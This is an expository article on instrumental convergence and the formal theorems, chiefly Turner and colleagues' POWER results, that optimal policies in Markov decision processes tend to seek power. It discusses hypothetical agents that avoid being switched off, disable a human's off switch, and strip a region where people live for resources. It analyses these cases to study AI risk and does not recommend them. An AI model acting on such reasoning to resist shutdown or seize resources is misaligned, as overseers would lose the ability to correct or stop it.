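# Formal theorems on power-seeking by optimal and trained policies

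## Instrumental convergence and Markov decision processes

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else, as most people want money. Since 2008 a number of writers have applied the idea to artificial intelligence, arguing that a machine with almost any goal would be better able to achieve it by staying switched on, keeping that goal unchanged and gathering resources. A capable machine might then resist its operators even if nobody built it to be hostile. Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI often rely on this reasoning.

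For years the case for instrumental convergence consisted mostly of thought experiments. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) sought to formalize it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They prove that, in certain environments, keeping options open is optimal for most of the goals an agent could have.

### The informal argument

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He started from a broad definition of an intelligent system, which he described in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) as one that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. The system can have any goal and be built in any way.

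Omohundro's example is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play once someone turns it off, so an action that lets someone do this scores very badly against its goal. A robot that picks actions by their score will therefore act to prevent being turned off. The goal of playing chess is enough to produce this behavior, without any fear of death. Omohundro reasons about resources in the same way, since space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal. An agent also has reason to keep its current goal. For example, a book-loving agent would resist being given the goal of burning books, because it would then work against what it now values. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that benefits from adding retaliation to its goals and letting its rivals know. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to chess and the off switch,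 and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but dropped the word "drive", which suggested to him an inner urge that willpower might resist. He remarked that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though filing one serves many human goals. He paired the idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If this is right, we can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence alone, and instrumental convergence was meant to restore some predictability.

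Bostrom lists five things that would serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations:

- self-preservation
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent's final goals stay as they are
- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- resources

His argument for the first assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, an agent that still exists later can act to advance the goal, so it has a reason to preserve itself. He added several qualifications. An agent that can copy itself may place little value on the survival of any particular copy. For an agent that faces equally strong rivals, or that lacks efficient ways to turn raw matter into something useful, expansion may not be worth the resources it takes. Knowing what an agent has reason to acquire is also not enough to predict which actions it will take to acquire it.

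Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the word "power" hardly appears in either man's paper. Later writers adopted it as a general term for survival, resources and knowledge, since all three increase what an agent can do.

### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Bostrom's statement of the thesis says that certain means would help with many goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. J. Dmitri Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*, and both deny that the first claim is enough to establish the second.

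Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which might well help him achieve his ends. He isn't at all likely to try, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. Thorstad's example is a bank robbery. Money serves many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

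The examples expose different gaps. Gallow's concerns the downsides of getting the means, and Thorstad's concerns everything else the agent values. Some people have answered Gallow that a superintelligence could get resources and technology with little downside. He replies that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the downsides small has already assumed something about the agent's desires.

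Both gaps close, at least in theory, if we ask the stricter question of which action is best for the agent after counting every drawback and everything it values. Turner and colleagues define POWER as a measure of how well an agent could do from a given position across many goals, and they separately ask for how many goals a given action is best. Whether a real machine would take the best action is another question.

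### The dispute of 2019

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two went together in primates, they wrote, because intelligence helped our ancestors win social dominance. But AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Turner and colleagues later accurately cited the article for the view that such fears come from anthropomorphising machines.

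Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in the Facebook thread that followed, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy model in which an agent earns reward only by fetching coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the optimal solution then includes pressing the button, even though the agent was not designed with a survival instinct.

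LeCun answered that the instinct would vanish once the coffee had arrived, that only a very stupid designer would leave safeguards out of the objective, and that people could amend a bad objective when problems appeared. If all that failed, they could attack the machine physically or build a second machine to neutralise it. Zador questioned whether switching off the human was optimal, since humans might retaliate and a robot too strong to fear retaliation would have endless other ways to protect itself. Russell replied that it was optimal in the model he had defined. The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the disagreement came down to whether people could fix misaligned objectives and how sure of that they needed to be.

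In much of this debate, the participants were addressing different questions. Russell had fixed one environment and one goal. Zador doubted that the environment resembled the real world, and LeCun doubted that anyone would choose the goal. Alexander Turner later wrote in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants should have fixed the environment, stated their beliefs about what objective the agent might have, and then argued about the probability that seeking power is optimal.

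The informal dispute has changed little since. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute answers that a person sent for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources.

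### A map with four states

Russell's toy model and the models in most of the theorems are Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP models choice over time using states, actions, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. A state describes everything the model includes about the situation at one moment. "Markov" means that the probabilities of moving to each next state depend only on the current state and action.

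One example is a robot on a map with four states: Start, Off, Room A and Room B. The robot has the same two actions, left and right, in every state.

| State | *left* leads to | *right* leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Room A |
| Off | Off | Off |
| Room A | Room A | Room B |
| Room B | Room A | Room B |

This table is the transition function. Here every move is certain, but in general the function gives probabilities. If the door to Room A jammed one time in ten, going right from Start would lead to Room A with probability 0.9 and leave the robot at Start with probability 0.1. Off represents shutdown and is a terminal state, which means the agent can never leave it. Neither room is terminal, because the robot can always walk from one to the other.

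So far the robot has no goal. Turner and colleagues call a model at this stage a "rewardless MDP", and they add the goal separately as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state. Suppose Start gets 0, Off gets 0.5, Room A gets 0.2 and Room B gets 0.8. The robot collects the number for its current state at every time step, including steps it spends in Off. It can collect reward while switched off because the number represents how well some goal is going, and a goal such as saving electricity goes well while the machine is off. Tarsney notes that treating a goal as a sum of rewards collected moment by moment is itself a fairly specific assumption about final goals.

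A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. With two actions in each of four states, there are 2⁴ = 16 policies, but they produce only four different paths from Start. The robot can go to Off and stay there, go to Room A and stay there, pass through Room A and stay in Room B, or move back and forth between the rooms forever.

To compare these paths one needs to weigh early reward against late reward. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay; near 1, the agent is farsighted. If the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its total discounted reward is

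R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + …

and the value of a policy at a state is this total when the agent starts there and follows the policy. (Where chance plays a part, the value is the average total.)

Let γ be 0.9 and take the policy "always go right". The robot is at Start, then in Room A, then in Room B from the second step onwards:

0 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9² × 0.8 + 0.9³ × 0.8 + …

Room A contributes 0.18. The first Room B term is 0.648 and each later one is 0.9 times the one before, so they sum to 0.648 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.48. The value of the policy at Start is 6.66. Going to Off is worth 4.5, walking back and forth about 4.36, and staying in Room A 1.8.

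A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward, whichever state the agent starts from. "Always go right" is optimal here, because going right is also best from either room. Every reward function has at least one optimal policy. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

The discount rate can change which policy is optimal. At γ = 0.3, going to Off is worth about 0.21 and always going right only about 0.16, because the poor reward in Room A comes first and the good reward in Room B comes too late to make up for it. The two policies tie at γ = 0.5. Russell's coffee example also depends on the discount rate. If pressing the button takes one time step and γ is 0.9, the delay reduces the coffee's value by a tenth, so pressing is worthwhile only when the human would otherwise switch the agent off with a probability above 10%. The "however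 small" claim holds if the agent can press the button without delay or doesn't discount at all.

If the two rooms swap rewards while the map and γ = 0.9 stay the same, Room A gets 0.8 and Room B gets 0.2. The best path is now to enter Room A and stay there, for a value of 7.2. This reward function ranks the rooms in the opposite order from the first one, but under both, the optimal robot starts by going right, away from shutdown. If Off and Room B swap rewards in the first reward function instead, Off gets 0.8 and Room B gets 0.5. Going straight to Off is then worth 7.2 and always going right is worth 4.23, so the optimal robot shuts itself down.

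Neither side in 2019 could have settled the matter with a single goal, since some reward functions support one side and some support the other. The theorems address the statistical question of what optimal policies have in common when the environment is fixed and the reward function varies. On this map, the question is whether going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left, and whether the table of moves alone is enough to show it.

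## Three ways to measure power

On the four-state map, a robot in Room A seems better placed than a robot in Off, whichever states its goal favors. To prove anything about this, we need a definition of "better placed" that doesn't depend on one goal. Researchers have treated power as a stock of resources, as the number of situations an agent can bring about, and as how well the agent could do on average across many goals. Turner's theorems use the average, whose advantages are easier to see after looking at the other two.

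### Resources in a universe of regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tests the claim that a powerful machine would leave people alone. The physicist Frank Tipler, for instance, had argued that the universe has so many resources that such a machine would have no reason to compete with us.

The model universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every time step, the agent chooses one action for each region. It also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it allocates there. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. A plan lists all the actions and allocations until the agent halts, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources it needs at every step. Almost anything can be a resource, including fuel, matter and technology. For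 example, owning a machine can unlock actions that turn some resources into others.

The agent's goal is a utility function that looks only at how things end up. It gives a number to the final state of each region, and the total is the sum:

U(s₁, …, sₙ) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent carries out whichever feasible plan has the highest total utility. Because this total is a sum over regions, we can define "the agent doesn't care about region h" exactly, to mean that its utility in h is the same whatever happens. Anything it does in h is then for the sake of the other regions.

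Now suppose the agent doesn't care about h, and let u be the most it can achieve elsewhere without taking resources from h. Suppose also that some way of exploiting h returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". If the resources from h allow a plan worth more than u elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes at least one resource-producing action in h, because a plan that takes nothing from h can't do better than u.

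The main result has two proven variants. First, if the cheap lunch uses only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan exploits h, even if the resources gained are useless, because using idle resources doesn't lower the agent's utility. Second, if the agent cares about h but its utility there can vary by at most Δu, the main result still holds as long as the better plan has utility above u + Δu.

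The toy example is the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or vice versa. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

One example has two regions of three cells each, h (1 0 1) and g (0 0 0). People live in h, but the agent's score doesn't depend on it. The agent gets one point for every 1 in g. If it leaves h alone, it can score at most one point, by burning one cell of g to turn another into a 1. If it burns all of h, it has enough energy to turn g into 1 1 1 and score three points. So u is 1, a plan worth 3 exists, and the theorem applies. More generally, if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has cells, every optimal plan burns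 all of h or all but one of its cells.

If the agent cares a little about h, getting 0.6 points for each 1 there, its best plan is now to burn only the 0 in h. This leaves both regions at 1 X 1, for 3.2 points, and harms the people in h only if they needed the middle cell. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent in this model interferes with h whatever its values are. That is slightly too strong, since an agent that puts the highest weight on h and finds it already full of 1s has no reason to touch it. But this exception protects people only if their region already looks the way the agent wants.

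In the model, an agent trades only while trade brings in more than taking the resources by force, which partly undercuts the expectation that machines will prefer trade. Tipler pointed to richer regions elsewhere, but these don't give the agent enough reason to spare the Earth, because it can exploit both. One would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, given that each square meter of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. However, this is a judgment about actual resource use, which the theorems can't establish.

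They admit that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious, and much of the conclusion does follow from the setup. Extra resources can't hurt the agent because they only add feasible plans. The agent is also close to omniscient, so the theorems don't show what a more limited machine would manage to find. And because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on, its death has to be modeled by a special rule, such as one under which it loses all its useful actions once certain regions enter certain states.

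The model has two further drawbacks for measuring power. The modeler has to decide in advance what the resources are, and the main theorem applies only if those resources are useful enough, which depends on the utility function. The theorem doesn't show how many utility functions meet this condition.

### Counting what the agent can reach

Empowerment is a measure from information theory that requires neither a list of resources nor a goal. Christoph Salge and colleagues defined it in 2014 as the maximum possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing tells you about another. An agent whose actions don't affect what it will observe has zero empowerment, even if its observations vary widely by chance.

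When nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach. On the four-state map, a robot in Off can reach only Off, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. From Room A it can be in either room at any later time, which gives 1 bit. From Start it can be in Off, Room A or Room B after two steps, which gives about 1.58 bits. This ranking looks right. The measure has also worked in games, where, according to Turner and colleagues, agents behave as adversaries when they minimize a human player's empowerment and are helpful when they maximize it.

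Turner and colleagues nevertheless think empowerment can mislead. Somebody has to choose n, and the definition doesn't connect that choice to how much the agent cares about the future. Making n very large doesn't always help, because the result can depend on whether n is odd or even. For example, a robot might start at a hub with two side rooms and have to move at every step. If n is odd, it can end up in either side room, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but if n is even, it always ends up back at the hub, so its empowerment is 0.

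The other problem is that empowerment measures the agent's choice of states at a single time, not its choice of sequences. For example, suppose two buildings each have rooms A and B on the ground floor and rooms C and D upstairs, and a robot that goes upstairs stays in the room it reaches. In the first building, the stairs from A lead only to C and the stairs from B lead only to D. In the second, each ground-floor room has stairs to both upstairs rooms. In both buildings, a robot at the entrance can be in either A or B after one step and in either C or D after any larger number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But if its goal rewards being in A and then in D, it can do both only in the second building.

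### POWER as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues start from what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Turner mentioned that the French *pouvoir* means both "power" and "to be able to".

Turner arrived at the idea while working on a more practical problem, how to stop robots from breaking things. He penalized an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. In one test, the agent took a slightly longer path instead of shoving a box irreversibly into a corner, although nobody had told it that the box mattered. Turner said on AXRP that he had no formal explanation of why random goals should protect the things people care about, and wrote the paper on power to find one.

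The building block is the optimal value V*(s, γ), the total discounted reward that the best policy for a reward function R earns from state s. It measures how well an agent with that goal could do. To cover many goals, one draws reward functions at random and averages their optimal values. In the paper's main numerical example, each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

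On the four-state map with γ = 0.9, a robot in Off collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, and the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … add up to 10, so the average optimal value is 5. In Room A, the robot first collects Room A's reward, which also averages 1/2. From the next step on, it can collect the higher of the two rooms' rewards forever. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3, and the remaining weights add up to 9, so the average optimal value is 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5.

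Room A scores higher, as it should. But both totals include the reward for the robot's current state, which it can't control. They also grow with γ for a reason unrelated to control, which is that the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the average value of Off from 5 to 50, even though the robot there has no more control than before. As γ approaches 1, the total grows without limit.

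POWER corrects both faults. It subtracts the current state's reward, which leaves the weights γ + γ² + γ³ + …, adding up to γ/(1 − γ). It then multiplies by the inverse of that sum, so that the weights add up to 1:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

With γ = 0.9, the factor in front is 1/9. The POWER of Off is (5 − 0.5)/9 = 1/2, and that of Room A is (6.5 − 0.5)/9 = 2/3. Both values are the same for every discount rate between 0 and 1. POWER is the reward per step, from the next step on, that an agent could get on average if it played perfectly for a randomly drawn goal.

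The 2/3 depends on both options being lasting ones. Suppose the robot could stay in Room A as long as it liked but had to leave Room B immediately and return to A. Turner and colleagues work out this case too, and the POWER of Room A becomes

(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. When Room B is the better room, the robot now enjoys it only every other step. At the other extreme, POWER is highest where an agent can reach every state in one step and remain in whichever it likes best. With uniform rewards the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so no state on a four-state map can have POWER above 4/5.

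POWER gives better results in the cases that cause trouble for empowerment. At the hub with two side rooms, POWER follows the same formula as for the restricted Room A and approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1. At the entrance to the building with the fuller set of stairs, POWER is 2/3 for every discount rate. In the other building, it is 37/60, or about 0.62, when γ = 1/2, because the robot has to choose a pair of rooms together. The difference disappears as γ approaches 1, when only the room upstairs matters.

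Turner and colleagues then define one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads to a state with at least as much POWER, on average when the outcome is uncertain. On the four-state map, going right from Start seeks more POWER than going left, because right leads to Room A, which has POWER 2/3, and left leads to Off, which has 1/2.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. So for a farsighted agent, only moves that are slow or impossible to undo can change POWER substantially.

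All these values depend on how we draw the rewards. If we knew that the agent's reward function gave 1 to Off and 0 to everything else, Off would have a POWER of 1, Room A would have 0, and shutting down would count as seeking POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each way of drawing rewards with the versions of it that swap rewards between states.

### When gaining power is a detour

POWER is an average of optimal values, but this doesn't imply that an optimal agent will usually take the action that leads to more of it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with uniform rewards and a discount rate approaching 1. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

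These numbers arise, for example, on a map with three rooms and one-way doors. From the start, the robot can go to the North Room or the East Room. One door leads from the North Room to the East Room, and another from the East Room to a Back Room. The robot can stay in any of the three rooms indefinitely.

| First move | Rooms where the robot can end up | POWER after the move | Share of reward functions for which the move is optimal |
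|---|---|---|---|
| North Room | North, East, Back | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| East Room | East, Back | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the North Room has the highest reward, the robot should go there and stay. Each room has the same chance of being best, so this happens a third of the time. Otherwise the best room is one the robot can reach through the East Room, and going north first means spending one step in a worse room. A farsighted robot loses very little reward this way, but any loss means the detour is never optimal for those goals.

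POWER and the share of goals give different results because POWER is an average, which depends on the size of gains and losses, while the share depends only on which action is better for each goal. Going north brings a large gain for a third of the goals and a tiny loss for the rest, so it raises the average even though it is the worse action for two thirds of the goals.

On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. The person could take a moment to upgrade the device to reach that spot too, and would then have more power in the ordinary sense. But someone who wants to be in Paris will go straight there. Here, as on the three-room map, the more powerful position mostly offers outcomes that the agent could have reached directly, so a proof that optimal agents tend to seek power has to rule out such detours. But at a fork, where each path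 leads to outcomes that the other can't reach, Turner expects agents to tend to choose the path with more outcomes.

### Agents that cannot find the best policy

POWER measures what an agent could achieve if it played perfectly, which can be far more than any real agent would achieve. Suppose a shop has the winning lottery ticket on its shelf. The best policy for a goal that involves money is to buy that ticket. By this measure, everyone near the shop could become rich, even though nobody knows which ticket to buy.

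In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for imperfect agents. It requires a rule, written *pol*, that takes a reward function and returns the policy the agent would follow if that were its goal. The value of this policy replaces the optimal value in the formula, and the same two corrections still apply. If *pol* always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

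Suppose a map has five lasting outcomes, two to the left of the starting point and three to the right. Each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent is very farsighted. At first the agent knows nothing about the map and walks to the same outcome whatever its goal. Its suboptimal POWER at the start is 1/2, the average of a single draw. Once it learns the left side, it can pick the better of the two outcomes there, and its suboptimal POWER rises to 2/3. When it knows the whole map, it can pick the best of all five, which gives 5/6. Ordinary POWER at the starting point is 5/6 throughout, because the map doesn't change.

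The two measures can also differ on which action seeks more power. When the agent knows only the left side, its power there is 2/3. If it goes right, it still walks to one fixed outcome, so its power is 1/2. Going left therefore seeks more power by the suboptimal measure, but going right seeks more by the ordinary measure, because three outcomes are available there and the best of three averages 3/4.

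An imperfect agent can therefore gain power either by moving to a better position or by getting better at using the one it has. The second way formalizes Bostrom's point about cognitive enhancement, which ordinary POWER leaves out because it assumes the agent already acts optimally. Calculating ordinary POWER requires only the map and a distribution over rewards, but the suboptimal version also requires specifying *pol*, which describes how the agent would behave under every goal it might have had.

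## Why more options win for most reward functions

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple.

Suppose only the ending matters, and a goal assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in some order. There are six possible orders:

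| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | right |

Going right is best in four of the six. Any three different numbers would give the same count.

We can also compare the counts without listing every order. If death is best in an order, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry makes the cherry best, so Pac-Man should go right. Different orders stay different after the swap, because swapping again recovers the original. So at least as many orders favor survival as favor death. The orders in which the apple is best also favor survival, but the swap leaves the apple best, so none of them is paired with an order that favors death. More orders therefore favor survival than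 death.

The main theorems extend this argument to Markov decision processes, where the agent collects reward all along its path and not only at the end.

### Options as time spent in each state

We can describe each of the four paths from Start on the four-state map by the total discounted time the robot spends in each state. At a discount rate of 0.9, they look like this:

| Path from Start | Start | Off | Room A | Room B |
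|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Off | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in Room A | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Pass through A, stay in B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Alternate between A and B | 1 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.26 |

Turner and colleagues call each row a visit distribution, and these rows are the agent's options. If chance affects the moves, each entry is an average. The value of a path is the sum of its row's entries, each multiplied by the reward of that state. With rewards of 0.2 in Room A and 0.8 in Room B, the third row gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 8.1 × 0.8 = 6.66, as before.

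A permutation of states maps each state to a state, with no two mapped to the same one. We can use it to rearrange the rewards in a reward function or the times in a row of the table. If we apply the same permutation to both, the value stays the same, because each reward is still multiplied by the same amount of time.

A set of options A "contains a copy of" another set B if a single permutation of the states turns every option in B into an option in A. The permutation must be an involution, meaning that applying it twice returns every state to its original position, so it can only swap states in pairs and leave the rest unchanged.

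On this map, the paths to the right include a copy of the path to the left. Swapping Off and Room A turns the row 1, 9, 0, 0 into 1, 0, 9, 0, the row for staying in Room A. Swapping Off and Room B wouldn't work, because no path puts the robot in Room B from the first step.

### Why some options don't count

The robot never needs to alternate between the rooms. If Room B has the higher reward, moving there permanently is better, and if Room A does, staying there is better. If the rewards are equal, all three paths on the right tie. Turner and colleagues call an option dominated if no combination of a reward function and a discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 makes it better than every other option.

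Removing dominated options never lowers the value the agent can achieve, because every reward function has a non-dominated option among its best ones. If several options tie for best, a tiny change to the rewards can put one of them strictly ahead of the others, and if the change is small enough, every option that was worse stays worse. The option now strictly ahead is non-dominated by definition, and it was already among the best before the change.

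The larger set has to match only the non-dominated options of the smaller one, which makes copies easier to find. For example, suppose a robot in Room C can stay there or move to Room D, which it can't leave. A robot in Room A has one more option, since it can also go back and forth between rooms. But both of Room A's non-dominated options have a match in Room C, so the extra option adds nothing to its POWER.

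### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions we get by permuting its rewards among the states. The six orders in the Pac-Man table form one orbit. On the four-state map, the orbit of a reward function with four different rewards has 24 members. Repeated rewards make the orbit smaller. If one state gets 1 and the rest get 0, the orbit has four members, one for each state that could get the 1.

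A statement holds for most reward functions, in the sense of Turner and colleagues, if it wins or ties a vote in every orbit. To compare two quantities f and g, such as the values of going right and going left, we require for every reward function R that

number of R′ in the orbit of R with f(R′) > g(R′) ≥ number of R′ in the orbit of R with f(R′) < g(R′)

Members of an orbit for which f and g are equal count for neither side. In the orbit with a single 1, going right is better if the 1 is in Room A or Room B, and going left is better if it is in Off. If the 1 is in Start, the two directions tie because the robot never collects it again. Going right is therefore better for two members of the orbit, and going left for one.

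Here is the count for the 24 ways of assigning the rewards 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to the four states:

| Discount rate | Going right is better | Going left is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 12 |

A very shortsighted robot cares almost only about its next state, so Room B hardly helps. Going right is then better for as many reward functions as the alternative is, and however shortsighted the robot is, it is never better for fewer.

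Turner and colleagues define the same relation for probability distributions over reward functions, which can represent someone's beliefs about an agent's goal. The orbit then consists of the permuted beliefs. Suppose we are 90% sure that the robot's only reward is a 1 in Off and 10% sure that it's a 1 in Room A. Moving these two probabilities around the four states gives twelve beliefs. Going right is more likely to be optimal under eight of them and going left under four, including our original belief.

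### The proof

Let left(R) be the most reward the robot can get by going left under reward function R, and let right(R) be the most it can get by going right. Let φ swap Off and Room A, and let φR be R with their rewards swapped.

1. Every option on the left has a counterpart on the right that is worth the same after the swap. The right may also offer something better. So left(R) ≤ right(φR) for every R.
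2. This also holds if we start from φR. Swapping twice changes nothing, so left(φR) ≤ right(R).
3. Now suppose R favors going left, so right(R) < left(R). Putting the inequalities together gives

left(φR) ≤ right(R) < left(R) ≤ right(φR)

So going right is better under φR. For example, the earlier rewards that made shutdown optimal were 0.8 in Off, 0.2 in Room A and 0.5 in Room B. With those rewards, going left was worth 7.2 and going right 4.23. After the swap, going left is worth 1.8 and going right 7.2, so the chain is 1.8 ≤ 4.23 < 7.2 ≤ 7.2.

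The swap sends each left-favoring member of an orbit to a right-favoring member of the same orbit, and never sends two to the same one. So each orbit has at least as many right-favoring members as left-favoring ones.

Step 2 needs an involution, as the three-room map shows. On that map, going through the North Room to reach the East or Back Room was a detour. Suppose we rotate the labels, so that East becomes North, Back becomes East and North becomes Back. Every path that begins by going east then turns into a path that begins by going north. No set of swaps achieves this, even though the result looks like a copy. The vote argument also fails. If the Back Room has the only reward, the robot should go east. The rotation moves that reward to the East Room, so the robot should still go east. Allowing rotations would therefore "prove" the false claim that the detour is usually optimal.

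### The two propositions

Turner and colleagues state the result for POWER as Proposition 6.6. If the options from state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options from state s′, then at every discount rate from 0 to 1, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded distributions over reward functions. Bounded means that rewards stay within fixed limits, which ensures that the averages exist. If s also has a non-dominated option outside that copy, then at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most of these distributions. The proof is the chain of inequalities above, with averages over reward functions in place of single values.

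When an agent's only reward is in Off, Off has more POWER than Room A. Moving the reward to Room A or Room B reverses the ranking. Off can therefore have more POWER for individual reward functions, but no orbit contains more reward functions that favor Off than favor Room A.

Proposition 6.9 concerns the choice of an action. Suppose that at state s, the options that begin with action a contain a copy of the options that begin with action a′. It has two parts, each with its own condition:

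- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, on average over where each action might lead, for most bounded distributions.
- If the agent can't get from s to any state that lies beyond a or a′ except by taking one of those two actions at s, or an action with exactly the same effects, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal, for most distributions of any kind.

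Both parts hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. The reverse statements fail at rates strictly between 0 and 1 if some non-dominated option from s begins with a and lies outside the copy.

The no-return condition is there because the options that begin with a′ include only those where the agent takes a′ every time it is at s. If the agent could return to s, it might take a different action the second time, so this set would leave out some of what it can do after a′.

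The condition on other routes keeps a third action from becoming optimal after the swap. Suppose a robot can enter a left room, a right room, or a hallway that leads only to the right room, and it can't leave either room once inside. The two rooms are mirror images, but if we assign the rewards 0, 1 and 2 to the rooms and the hallway in each of the six possible orders, with a discount rate of 0.9, going left is best in three orders, going directly right in two and taking the hallway in one. For example, going left is best when the hallway has reward 2, the left room 1 and the right room 0. Swapping the two rooms' rewards then makes taking the hallway best, rather than going directly right.

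The four-state map meets all the conditions. The robot can't return to Start, it has no third action, and moving to Room B and staying there is a non-dominated option outside the copy. So the table of moves alone shows that going right is optimal for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues also apply Proposition 6.9 to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. They suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, since breaking it removes options. This bears on Turner's original puzzle of why random goals should protect things people care about. Swapping the rewards for broken-vase states with those for matching intact-vase states turns a goal that favors breaking the vase into one that favors keeping it. However, such a swap exists only if the two sets of states in a real room match closely enough, and they describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy.

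### How much "most" guarantees

The propositions guarantee only that at least half of the members that aren't tied are on the side with more options. This is weaker than the everyday sense of "most", which suggests a clear majority, and often a large one. Turner and Tadepalli later prove higher fractions for cases with several suitable swaps.

Ties can also make up most of an orbit. Suppose Start had ten buttons, each leading to its own shutdown state, as well as the way right to Rooms A and B. If the robot is farsighted and the rewards all differ, the optimal action is the one that leads to the lasting place with the highest reward, out of twelve. Going right is optimal for one sixth of the orbit, and any given button for one twelfth. The remaining three quarters are ties between the two, because some other button is optimal. Proposition 6.9 correctly ranks going right above each individual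 button, even though pressing one of the ten is optimal for five sixths of the orbit.

Results about pairs of options also don't necessarily combine into a ranking of several options. Turner and colleagues point out that one comparison may hold for different orbit members than another does. With three terminal states X, Y and Z, the POWER of each is its reward. If the three rewards differ, Y has at least as much POWER as X for half of the orbit, and Z has at least as much as Y for half of it. But the full ranking, with X lowest and Z highest, holds for only a sixth of the orbit.

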